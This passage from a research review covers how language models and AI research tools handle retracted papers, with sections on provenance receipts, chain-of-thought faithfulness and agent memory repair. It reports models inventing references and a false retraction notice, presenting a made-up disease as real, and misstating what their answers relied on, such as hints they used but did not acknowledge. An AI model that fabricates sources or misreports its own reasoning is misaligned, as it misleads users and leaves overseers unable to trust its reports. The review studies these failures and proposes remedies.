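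The grading task did not include a question about retraction, so the model might have had the information without using it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* therefore asked three open models, without web access, whether papers had been retracted. The test used 161 of the same well-known papers, all retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19, so the models missed between 82% and 88%.

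The models seldom said that a sound paper had been retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound papers, they did so 28 times in about 48,800 usable answers. Given the full texts, they did so 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, although nearly as many responses were unusable. A "yes" was therefore informative, but the accompanying explanation usually wasn't. For one sound mathematics paper, a model wrote a complete retraction notice that named the wrong journal and falsely alleged plagiarism.

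False alarms were much more common in a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were his unretracted papers, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. The difference suggests that their answers depended partly on the author's reputation, so using them to clean up a reference list would lead to over-retraction.

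### Three reasons for a missed retraction

*The journal retracted the paper after the model's training data ended.* This explains few of the failures above. Only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious criticism after GPT-4o mini's October 2023 cutoff, and the three open models' training data extended at least nine months past the last of the 161 retractions. But it fully explains why existing models miss a new retraction, because their weights can't contain any information about it.

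The training data very likely mentioned many of these retractions, since they were widely reported, though outsiders can't check without the data. All three open models recognised the same 14 papers, when chance would have produced an overlap of less than one, so they had probably learned from similar texts. The study suggests that models either lose most information about retractions or store it in a form they seldom retrieve when given a title and abstract. In many of the wrong answers, the models simply noted that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction.

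*The search index doesn't show that the paper was retracted.* This affects tools that look up papers before answering. For *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review reporters asked four research tools questions in June 2025 based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the test was repeated in August, it cited five. Other changes to the product may have contributed, but missing retraction data most likely caused most of the earlier failures.

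A tool can also omit a retraction from its answer even when its index lists the paper as retracted. Aaron Tay, a librarian in Singapore, found that scite assistant and Primo Research Assistant had records marked as retracted but summarised the papers without mentioning the retractions.

### What web access adds

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay compares a famous retraction with one that had received almost no attention. OpenAI's and Google's "Deep Research" tools, which search the open web, reported both. Ai2 ScholarQA, which searches a collection of papers, reported only the famous one, perhaps because it relied on other papers' discussion of the case. Undermind, another research tool, reported only the obscure one. Its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, while its record of the famous paper did not.

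In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most-cited retracted papers and five very recent retractions. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it was retracted and why. They counted a vague phrase such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

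| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three are products for researchers. The study suggests that these products' databases may not be synchronised often enough with sources that record retractions, although it didn't test this. Labenbacher and colleagues also tried OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, which was fully correct in two of 13 cases. Asking the same question twice often changed the result. For Consensus, the second answer received a different mark about a quarter of the time.

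A tool can also avoid citing retracted papers by inventing references instead. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 conclusions about stem cells from retracted papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. GPT-4o relied on a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about three-fifths of them. Grok 3 relied on one in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32 of them. DeepSeek-V3 relied on a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

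These studies used different papers and questions, so they don't reliably measure how much web access helps. Tay's comparison suggests it helps a great deal when the tool finds the notice. But ChatGPT 5 failed seven times out of 15 even though it could search, so search access alone is not enough.

Newer models have superseded all the models named in these tests, including the three open ones, although anyone who downloaded the open models can still use them. The error rates therefore describe products from 2024 and 2025. McIntosh and Agrawal's examples show that ChatGPT still made such mistakes in late 2026, but not whether it made them less often.

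### How retracted papers enter training data

Retracted papers normally stay online, so developers can collect them as training data. Gracia found retracted papers in the peS2o corpus. Developers also collect news stories, blog posts and later papers that repeat the retracted claims.

Some publishers sell AI companies access to their archives. In 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for training AI. Wiley and other publishers have made similar deals. Public accounts of the Informa agreement don't mention a step for removing retracted papers, although the companies may have one. Publishers have little financial reason to add one, because they would have to recheck the archive whenever new retraction notices appeared and would have less text to sell.

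### A disease that never existed

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024, she and her team invented "bixonimania", a darkening of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two *preprints*, papers posted online without peer review.

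The preprints were easy to recognise as fakes. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

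She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl's use as training data. But the first blog post dated from March 2024, only weeks before those answers. A few weeks is very little time to collect new text, train a model on it and release it, so the chatbots probably found the early posts by searching the web. A chatbot with web access can find corrections this way, but it can also pick up a new error before anyone has corrected it.

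The error then entered the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition in their discussion and cite one of the preprints. The measurements didn't depend on that sentence, but Osmanovic Thunström believes the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026.

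The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), stayed online from 6 May 2024 until 10 April 2026, when the server withdrew it as fabricated. Until then, a program that checked the preprint's status would have found nothing wrong. *Nature* had reported on the experiment three days before the withdrawal, and several chatbots corrected their answers after that report.

### Filters, labels and live checks

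Developers can use free lists to remove retracted papers before training, which prevents a model from learning directly from papers already known to be bad. This doesn't address papers retracted later, and it leaves in place any articles that repeat the retracted papers' claims. Developers should also keep the retraction notices, because a model trained on neither a paper nor its notice would have no information about the paper when a user asked about it.

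Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has applied such a filter unless the developer describes the training data. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure for "AI scientist" systems, which generate hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers, and recommends that tests of these systems score how they handle retractions. Many of these systems use an automated reviewer to choose which ideas to pursue, and a reviewer that rewards only novelty and fluent writing doesn't penalize them for relying on retracted evidence. Such a system could build on a retracted result many times before a person noticed, though the paper doesn't show that this has already happened on a large scale.

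Retraction labels in a model's input work for some tasks. Three papers in the sample of supposedly sound articles had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the open models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers. Thelwall and colleagues had also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and GPT-4o mini gave these average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. But when Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page, the summaries from OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention the retraction. Labels in the training text look less promising. Publishers had probably labelled most of the 161 well-known papers before the open models' training data ended, but the models still missed most of the retractions.

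A *live check* looks up each paper's status when the tool answers. Tay recommends that the software compare the papers it finds with the Retraction Watch database and leave out retracted ones by default. If a user needs a retracted paper, perhaps for a history of the field, the software should mark the citation and give the model the retraction notice. For an uploaded PDF, the software can extract the paper's identifier and look that up. Tay suggests that ordinary code add the marks, since a language model may drop them.

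This is the most useful of the three fixes for any tool that cites papers. It works with existing models, covers retractions that came after training, and doesn't require the model to judge the research. The last point matters because Gemma 3, when asked, reported "clear errors" in nearly every sound paper. But the check depends on its data, and Retraction Watch's co-founder Ivan Oransky doesn't describe the database as comprehensive. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from a New York cancer centre, therefore asks developers to combine several sources and show the date of their information.

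A live check also needs a paper to look up. If an assistant cites trial A for the claim that the drug lowers mortality, the check can find the retraction, and the assistant can then look for other evidence and find trials B and C. If model M1 makes the same claim from its weights without a citation, the check has no paper to look up. If M1 adds a citation afterwards, the check can show whether that paper has been retracted, but not whether the claim came from it.

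## Whether a model's stated reasons are what its conclusions rest on

A language model can settle on a claim first and then pick a paper to cite for it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested for this using passages whose only connection to a claim was four words the researchers had pasted in. Across four datasets, a model cited such a passage in 10.7% of cases. Using citations like these to decide what to retract would remove claims that never depended on the cited paper and miss what they did depend on.

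Software can log every document a model reads, but the log doesn't show which documents the model used or which would have been enough to support its conclusion, so the model often has to record this itself.

### Receipts and an audit

Choudhary asks the model for its reasons when it creates an item, and tests them later. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet read the 300 cancer abstracts and built a *knowledge graph*, a network of linked facts. It contained 24,381 items:

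- 2,784 *claims* taken directly from the abstracts
- 165 *merges*, each a decision that several names refer to the same thing
- 21,373 *inferred links*, which software derived from the claims and merges using fixed rules
- 59 *summaries* of groups of related entries

Each item has a *receipt*, a list of up to eight support sets. A program uses the receipts the way de Kleer's system uses its labels, but here a language model supplies many of the justifications.

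A receipt therefore predicts whether the item would survive a given withdrawal, and the audit checks that prediction. For every merge and summary whose receipt mentions withdrawn evidence, the audit prompts the model with the surviving evidence and its earlier conclusion, to test whether it would still reach that conclusion. The audit runs this prompt five times because the answers vary. An item counts as live if at least four answers are yes, dead if at most one is, and undecided otherwise.

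Choudhary audited two withdrawals. The first removed the 61 retracted papers, and the second removed every fact that used a type of relationship judged unsound. The percentages below exclude undecided items.

| Items | What was withdrawn | Number audited | Receipt correct | Wrongly kept | Wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | Retracted papers | 21 | 68.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Merges | A type of relationship | 29 | 84.6% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
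| Summaries | Retracted papers | 7 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Summaries | A type of relationship | 25 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0% |

The samples are small (the 66.7% is four summaries out of six), so Choudhary tried ten more withdrawals, each of a random tenth of the documents. The receipts led to 41.3% of 109 summaries and 18.1% of 238 merges being wrongly kept, so summaries still did worse than merges, but by less. Again, no summary was wrongly deleted. Wrongly keeping an item is more dangerous than wrongly deleting one, because nobody has a reason to check an item that stays in the graph.

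### One receipt per sentence

The summaries did badly largely because of how the system stored the sources the model listed. The prompt asked what each sentence rested on, but the software put all the answers in one list and treated each as enough to support the whole summary. If one sentence rests on trial A and another on trial C, the list contains {A} and {C}. When A is retracted, {C} is still intact, so the program keeps both sentences, even though one of them rested on A.

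Choudhary tried two other formats. In the first, the prompt asked only for sets that supported the entire summary, and the program kept no dead summaries. But the model seldom listed alternatives, so the program deleted nearly every summary affected by a withdrawal. The second format used a separate receipt for each sentence. These receipts were correct for 100% of the audited sentences after the paper retractions and 87.6% after the other withdrawal. Removing only the dead sentences kept at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries.

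The separate receipts also changed the summaries from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven. Short, single-fact sentences are easier to check, but a reader may not want a summary made of them.

To measure the practical effect, Choudhary ran 300 keyword searches and counted those with a dead item among the first ten results.

| Clean-up method | After the paper retractions | After withdrawing a type of relationship |
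|---|---|---|
| Delete only the directly extracted claims | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow every receipt | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last method still returned at least 99.8% of what a perfect clean-up would have. Deleting everything whose receipt mentioned withdrawn evidence removed all contamination but lost up to 1.6 percentage points of valid results.

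These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. Most of the graph is inferred links, and software can work out their receipts exactly from the rules, given the claims and merges. Much of the improvement probably comes from these links. The receipts for the whole graph cost only about 30 cents.

### Why rebuilding the graph was no check

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers doesn't reliably show what they contributed, because the graph can change even when the papers stay the same. Choudhary first built it twice from the same 300 abstracts. The two versions had no summaries in common, and 29,475 items appeared in only one of them. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers produced a difference of only 6,248 items, presumably smaller because that build reused the model's saved answers wherever the prompts hadn't changed.

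An item missing from a fresh rebuild may have depended on a retracted paper, or the model may have written something else this time. Comparing the versions can't show which explanation is right. The audit avoids this problem by asking about one item at a time while keeping the surviving evidence fixed.

### What the audit can miss

The audit measures liveness, not groundedness, so it can't detect when Claude confirms an item from memory even though no surviving abstract supports it. Choudhary calls this the most serious failure when there is a legal duty to erase data.

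Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this, because it may have memorized the same fact. Claude Opus agreed with Sonnet on more than 90% of the decided items. Choudhary also tried hiding the earlier conclusion, expecting the model to confirm fewer items. It confirmed more merges instead, apparently because it relied on how the names looked and on its prior knowledge. People could measure groundedness by reading the surviving abstracts. Choudhary has published the materials for this check but has not carried it out.

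The audit also covers only items whose receipts list withdrawn evidence. If the model used a retracted paper but left it off the receipt, the clean-up keeps the item and the audit doesn't cover it. The error rates in the table don't include such omissions.

Merges also had more accurate receipts than summaries did in a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions and in one that Opus built from the cancer abstracts. But the share of summaries wrongly kept ranged from 8% to 88%, so a developer can't assume that another system's error rate applies to their own. Two Claude models built the graphs, and no graph covered more than 300 documents.

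During the study, the software saved a usage-limit message as if it were the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two graphs came out empty. A separate check for empty graphs caught the problem, which no audit of reasons would have found.

### Whether written reasoning names what moved the answer

Receipts are a recent idea, and most of the evidence on models' stated reasons concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating this text as a faithful explanation. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must be sound reasoning. In an AI classification of 1,000 papers on the technique, 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of how the model worked.

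Some inaccurate explanations are more harmful than others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, measurements of its internal activity showed that it combined a rough estimate with exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues consider reasoning that omits such a shortcut incomplete but still useful once someone has checked it. They consider reasoning actively misleading when a model takes its answer from a hint and then invents a derivation.

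Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint and, when it changes the model's answer, checking whether the model acknowledges using it. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models in *Lie to Me* and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A system that saves only the answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements.

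Agents get much of their information from tools, and this seems to make their stated reasoning a less complete record of what influenced their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models …*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. When a model adapted its answer to those preferences, its reasoning was less likely to record that decision if the information had come from a tool than if the same words were in the user's message. This held for all 15 models. Telling the models to attribute everything to its source narrowed the gap for seven and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models disclosed less of what they had taken from the user's message. Preferences aren't evidence, so the effect may differ for retrieved papers.

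*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a receipt, meaning a model's own statement of what its answer relied on. Each model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, then ended with a line stating what it had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

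When a suggestion influenced their answers, nine of eleven leading models mentioned it in only 1–31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, mentioned it more often, but when a suggestion had made no difference, they still credited it in 65% and 23% of cases, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues took responses from four smaller models, corrected only the line stating what the model had relied on, and trained each model on its own corrected responses. The models' accuracy in reporting what they had relied on rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where guessing scores 0.50. Training a model instead to admit the influence in its reasoning left its final statement no more accurate than guessing.

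A model could score perfectly on this test and still not produce a usable receipt, because the test removes only one source at a time. Claim Z survives the loss of any one trial, so the correct final line would be that the model relied on none of them. Receipts avoid this problem because they require the model to list alternatives.

Some of the apparent dishonesty in models' stated reasons may be incompleteness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), models that left out a hint once often mentioned it when they answered the question again. For one type of hint, a small Gemma model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, although two other models stayed below 50%. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) found in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that most models seldom concealed their use of a hint that took real work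 to decode. These results are encouraging about the models' honesty but less helpful for tracing, because a stored record normally comes from one attempt, and a source it omits can't be traced from it, whether or not the model meant to hide that source.

Whether an answer is correct is also a poor guide to whether the model relied on its stated reasons. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that unfaithful reasoning was more common when a model had low confidence in its answer, but was not consistently linked to whether the answer was correct.

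### Whether the cited premises are enough

For a logic puzzle, software can check a stated reason without any information about the process that produced it. A *theorem prover* determines whether a conclusion must be true if certain premises are. The sentences first have to be translated into formal logic, and in both studies below a language model did some or all of the translation.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) had five models solve such puzzles step by step and name the premises behind each step. The prover confirmed 93% of the steps, and 85% on FOLIO, a set of expert-written puzzles. It rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single "if this, then that" rule, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of those that combined several inferences or only reworded something. As with summaries, narrow claims were confirmed more often. Some rejected steps may be valid, since the translation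 can fail.

People leave out premises too. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) checked 1,305 steps that people had written for FOLIO puzzles. In 230 of them, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises cited. But 191 of those conclusions did follow from the puzzle's full list of premises, so those steps had left out premises they needed.

In one puzzle, the first premise states that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second that he belonged to both the Prussian parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The conclusion is that some German politician belonged to both. The human solver cited only the second premise, which doesn't establish that Schmidt was German or a politician. If the first premise were withdrawn, a program following this record would keep the conclusion even though it no longer followed from the remaining premise.

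Of the remaining 39 failures, 21 were errors of human reasoning, and the rest came from faulty translations or mistakes in the dataset. Only 202 of the 386 complete solutions passed every check, partly because some had missing step numbers or untranslatable sentences, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well people reason.

A prover doesn't detect unneeded premises, because adding a premise never makes a valid step invalid. A model could therefore cite every premise at every step and pass. If one premise were later retracted, the program would delete sound conclusions that didn't need it. A developer can prevent this by removing the cited premises one at a time, rerunning the prover after each removal, and restoring any premise the step fails without. The premises that remain are a minimal support set.

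This shows that the stated reasoning is grounded in the puzzle, but not that it caused the model's conclusion. Canoğlu and Qara say that a confirmed step need not describe the model's internal reasoning. The method also requires conclusions that follow with certainty, so a prover can't decide whether two small trials are enough to show that a drug lowers mortality.

### Whether models give up a defeated conclusion

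An accurate record helps only if something acts on it. One option is to tell the model that a source has failed and let it revise its own conclusions. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on this ability. Each conversation sets out general rules and some facts, using invented words so that the model can't rely on memory. Later messages confirm a conclusion, defeat it with an exception, or add something irrelevant. After each message, the model answers whether the conclusion still holds and, in the conversations about general rules, whether the message strengthened or weakened it.

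In these conversations, most models accepted messages that supported a conclusion far more readily than messages that defeated one. GPT-5.1 gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time when a message defeated a conclusion it had already accepted. GPT-5 mini recognised 95.4% of such messages as weakening the conclusion, but answered correctly in only 20.3% of cases.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models understood the change and ignored it. When the question about the message's effect came first, most of the retested models became much worse at identifying that effect. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. Answering the main question first seems to have helped the models identify the effect.

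Letting a model reason at length can make a large difference. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting messages than on defeating ones with its thinking mode off, but only about one point more accurate with it on. GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering, yet its gap was as large as Qwen's with thinking off. The study tested only these two reasoning configurations, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

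They do support leaving the first step to software, which can check the receipts after a retraction without asking the agent whether its conclusion has changed. Choudhary's audit also avoids part of the difficulty because it leaves out the withdrawn evidence instead of asking the model to reason about a defeat.

### The case against self-written records

A sceptic could argue from this that a model's record of its own reasons is worthless. Models often misreport what influenced them, and nobody can tell from the text when they have.

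The argument is strong against untested explanations. Barez and colleagues claim no more than that, and they recommend checking written reasoning before relying on it. A receipt is easier to check because it predicts what will happen when particular evidence is removed. It can be useful even if the model reached its conclusion some other way, just as a proof can be valid even if its author first guessed the result.

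Another problem with the argument is that a flawed record can still be better than none. Choudhary's receipts for summaries were wrong more often than right, yet following every receipt still cut contaminated searches from 28.0% to 0.8%. If omissions made a record worthless, human records would be worthless too. The solvers in Ansari and Liza's data left out premises, as did the programmers whose design decisions Sandulu and colleagues studied.

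The sceptic is right about sources that the model never lists. A developer could look for some of these by removing a source and asking the model whether it would still reach items whose receipts don't mention it. This would take more work than auditing only the affected items, but it would test the part of the record that Choudhary's audit assumes is correct.

Even that test can remove only what the model was given to read. Suppose M1 learned claim Z from trial A during training and later writes note N after reading trial B. The note's receipt might list {B}, although B alone isn't enough to establish Z. When the journal retracts A, the program finds {B} intact and keeps the note. Nothing would trigger an audit of the note, and removing A from the model's reading would change nothing, because A wasn't part of that reading.

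## Withdrawing and rebuilding what an agent has derived

Suppose every item in an agent's memory carries a complete and correct list of what went into it. When a journal retracts trial A, the agent can then find the whole cascade, but it still has to decide what to do with each item. Deleting everything in it can be over-retraction, and the agent may need the lost conclusions for its work.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives a test for whether a repair is finished. Every belief still in use must either be independent of the withdrawn premise or be a replacement with its own independent justification.

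### Withdraw first, then rebuild

Zhao and colleagues designed their repair method, MemoRepair, for deletions, corrections and changes to a tool's interface. Suppose that an assistant wrote note N after reading all three trials, and later used N to write training question Q and a patient leaflet, L. After the retraction of trial A, MemoRepair would work as follows:

1. It finds the cascade by following links that record which items went into making which others. Here the cascade contains N, Q and L. Links that only mark two items as similar don't count.
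2. It withdraws the whole cascade, so the assistant can't retrieve any of it during the repair.
3. It builds replacements from whatever survives. Software reruns saved calculations, and a language model rewrites summaries and procedures. Here the model rewrites N from trials B and C, then Q and L from the new N.
4. It republishes a replacement only if it passes a set of checks and so did every rebuilt item that went into it. If the new N fails, Q and L stay withdrawn too.

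Like DRed, MemoRepair removes first and restores later. DRed restores a database row by running a query, but MemoRepair needs a language model to write new text, which costs money and can go wrong.

When Zhao and colleagues skipped the step of withdrawing everything first, the repair took about half as long, but the agent could use every outdated item until the repair finished. The final checks also need to cover both a replacement's format and its performance on sample tasks. Checking only format let 88.6% of faulty replacements through, and checking only performance let 29.8% through. The two kinds of check together caught all of them.

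### Choosing what to rebuild

Some items aren't worth rebuilding. MemoRepair gives each item a value, w, and a cost, c, and scores it as w − λc, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. It then looks for the set of items with the highest total score, provided that the set also includes everything those items depend on.

Here is an example with invented values and λ = 0.5:

| Item | Value | Cost | Score | Needs |
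|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note N | 1 | 6 | −2 | nothing else in the cascade |
| Question Q | 5 | 4 | 3 | N |
| Leaflet L | 2 | 6 | −1 | N |

Only Q has a positive score, but the program can't rebuild Q without N. Rebuilding both gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than rebuilding nothing. Adding L would lower the total to 0.

Comparing every permitted set works for three items but not for hundreds. MemoRepair therefore treats the problem as a network of pipes between an inlet and an outlet. Each item with a positive score gets a pipe from the inlet, and each item with a negative score gets a pipe to the outlet, with a capacity equal to the size of its score. A pipe of unlimited capacity also runs from each item to every item it needs.

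A *cut* divides the items into an inlet side, which the program rebuilds, and an outlet side, which it leaves out. The capacity of the cut is the total capacity of the pipes leading from the inlet side to the outlet side.

| Items to rebuild | Pipes that cross the cut | Cost of the cut | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | inlet to Q | 3 | 0 |
| N | inlet to Q, N to outlet | 5 | −2 |
| N and Q | N to outlet | 2 | 1 |
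| N and L | inlet to Q, N to outlet, L to outlet | 6 | −3 |
| N, Q and L | N to outlet, L to outlet | 3 | 0 |

In every row, the total score is 3 minus the capacity of the cut, so the minimum cut gives the best repair. Rebuilding Q without N would cut the unlimited pipe between them, so the minimum cut never does this. Fast algorithms for finding it have existed for decades. If the developer sets a fixed budget instead of λ, the task becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

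### How much could be rebuilt

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two collections of agent tasks. ToolBench records agents using software tools, and MemoryArena contains longer tasks spread over several sessions. The table gives the percentage of items that MemoRepair rebuilt and republished and, in brackets, the percentage it could have republished by attempting every repair. Both percentages exclude items for which the program had no repair method.

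| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a source | 22.4% (24.6%) | 5.1% (5.5%) |
| Correction of a source | 45.1% (48.8%) | 33.1% (35.6%) |
| Change to a tool's interface | 36.5% (38.7%) | 17.0% (18.4%) |

Choosing which items to repair saved 24% to 43% of the cost of attempting them all and lost few good replacements. But most items stayed withdrawn, especially after deletions, which, unlike corrections, don't supply a new version to rebuild from. In MemoryArena, stored records and answers usually needed the deleted item as an input, so they could not be rebuilt.

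The six existing memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items in use, and at least 92.4% of the agents' later actions relied on outdated information. MemoRepair's figure was zero because it withdraws the whole cascade, and deleting everything would also achieve this. Rebuilding added only a little to the task score, which Zhao and colleagues calculated from how many of the items each task needed were missing or outdated. After deletions on ToolBench, the score fell by 2.78 points when nothing was done, 1.96 when the program deleted the cascade, and 1.60 with MemoRepair.

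### Noticing a change and repairing it

MemShift, Xu and colleagues' test, shows why rebuilding can fail even when there is no doubt about what a memory system must rebuild. Each test case simulates a year of one person's e-mails, meetings, tasks and other records, from which a memory system derives 48 items. Six of these depend on the person's own definitions. For example, the person might define an "important contact" as anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. Software generates the records and computes the right answers, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

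For the items whose correct value has changed,

accuracy = (1 − m)r + ma.

- *m* is the share of changed items that the system failed to flag as outdated.
- *r* is the share of flagged items that the system recomputed and got right.
- *a* is the share of unflagged items that were right anyway, perhaps because a later record had prompted the system to derive a new value.

The two systems that scored 7.5% and 6.7% after a change of definition fail at different points in this formula:

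| Memory system | m | r | a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags a change | 1 | none recomputed | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Flags nearly every change, and a small model recomputes the value | about 0 | 6.7% | almost none left | 6.7% |

Adding detection to the first system would turn it into the second. By contrast, when exact rules do the recomputing, detection raises accuracy from 61.8% to 99.8%. The system without detection reaches 61.8% because it still derives new values when new records arrive, and the rules compute those correctly.

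Xu and colleagues tested four open models with roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters. None recomputed more than 25% of the changed definition-based values correctly, while exact recomputation got at least 91% right. Exact recomputation applies the same rules as the answer key, so it shows the best possible result, and a developer couldn't simply install it. The small models were weak at filtering and counting many records. After a change to the records, the main model nearly matched exact recomputation on facts it could read from them, such as a contact's employer (89.1% against 90.7%).

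One remedy is to have the model write a program for each definition and run it on the records. After the records changed, this raised the main model's accuracy on definition-based values by 57.4 percentage points, while exact recomputation raised it by 82.9 points. In a test on ten of the simulated lives, the programs recomputed 77% of these values correctly after changes to the records and 69% after changes of definition. The programs did worse than the model on ordinary facts after deletions, mostly because they returned values from deleted records.

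A stronger model also helps if it is given enough of the records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recomputed 50.0% of the definition-based values correctly from a limited selection of records and 91.8% from all the relevant ones. Using all the relevant records required reading up to 44,357 tokens (pieces of text) for a single value. The main small model recomputed only 7.1% correctly from the same records, so it was limited by its ability as well as by missing evidence.

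Programs are well suited to recomputing values that follow from a rule, such as the result of a meta-analysis. The VITALITY researchers recalculated thousands of meta-analyses without the retracted trials. Note N is a judgement written in prose, so a model or a person would have to rewrite it.

### Keeping the old record

Replacing an outdated record can destroy information that somebody will need. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, instead give each record one of four states:

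- *Active* records support current answers.
- Records that *need verification* depend on something that has changed. The agent can still use them, but its search ranks them lower.
- *Historical-only* records are mainly for questions about the past.
- *Superseded* records contain a value that newer evidence has replaced.

Suppose an agent records that a hotel has rooms available, draws a conclusion from this and uses it in a booking decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is full. The original record becomes superseded, the conclusion needs verification and the decision becomes historical-only. Another record about the same hotel stays active if it doesn't depend on rooms being available.

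The test used 100 invented cases with three questions each: one about the present, one that wrongly assumed the old fact still held, and one about the past. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while a method that rewrote old records in place got only 42% of them right. Over all 300 questions, PACMI was right on 99% and the best rival on 90%.

Most of that lead came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Without this check, PACMI made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions with such assumptions. Changing the states of dependent records made less difference. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the agent almost always retrieved the new evidence too, so it could often work out the answer without the state labels. The benefit might be clearer with a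 larger memory.

PACMI also doesn't check whether a dependent record has other support. If trial A were retracted, PACMI would mark claim Z as needing verification even though B and C still support it. This is less serious than wrongly deleting Z, because someone who checks the claim can restore it.

Even though trial A was never sound, the assistant may still need note N to explain why it recommended the drug in March and to find the people it told. But it can't keep N where the law requires erasure.

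### Actions that cannot be undone

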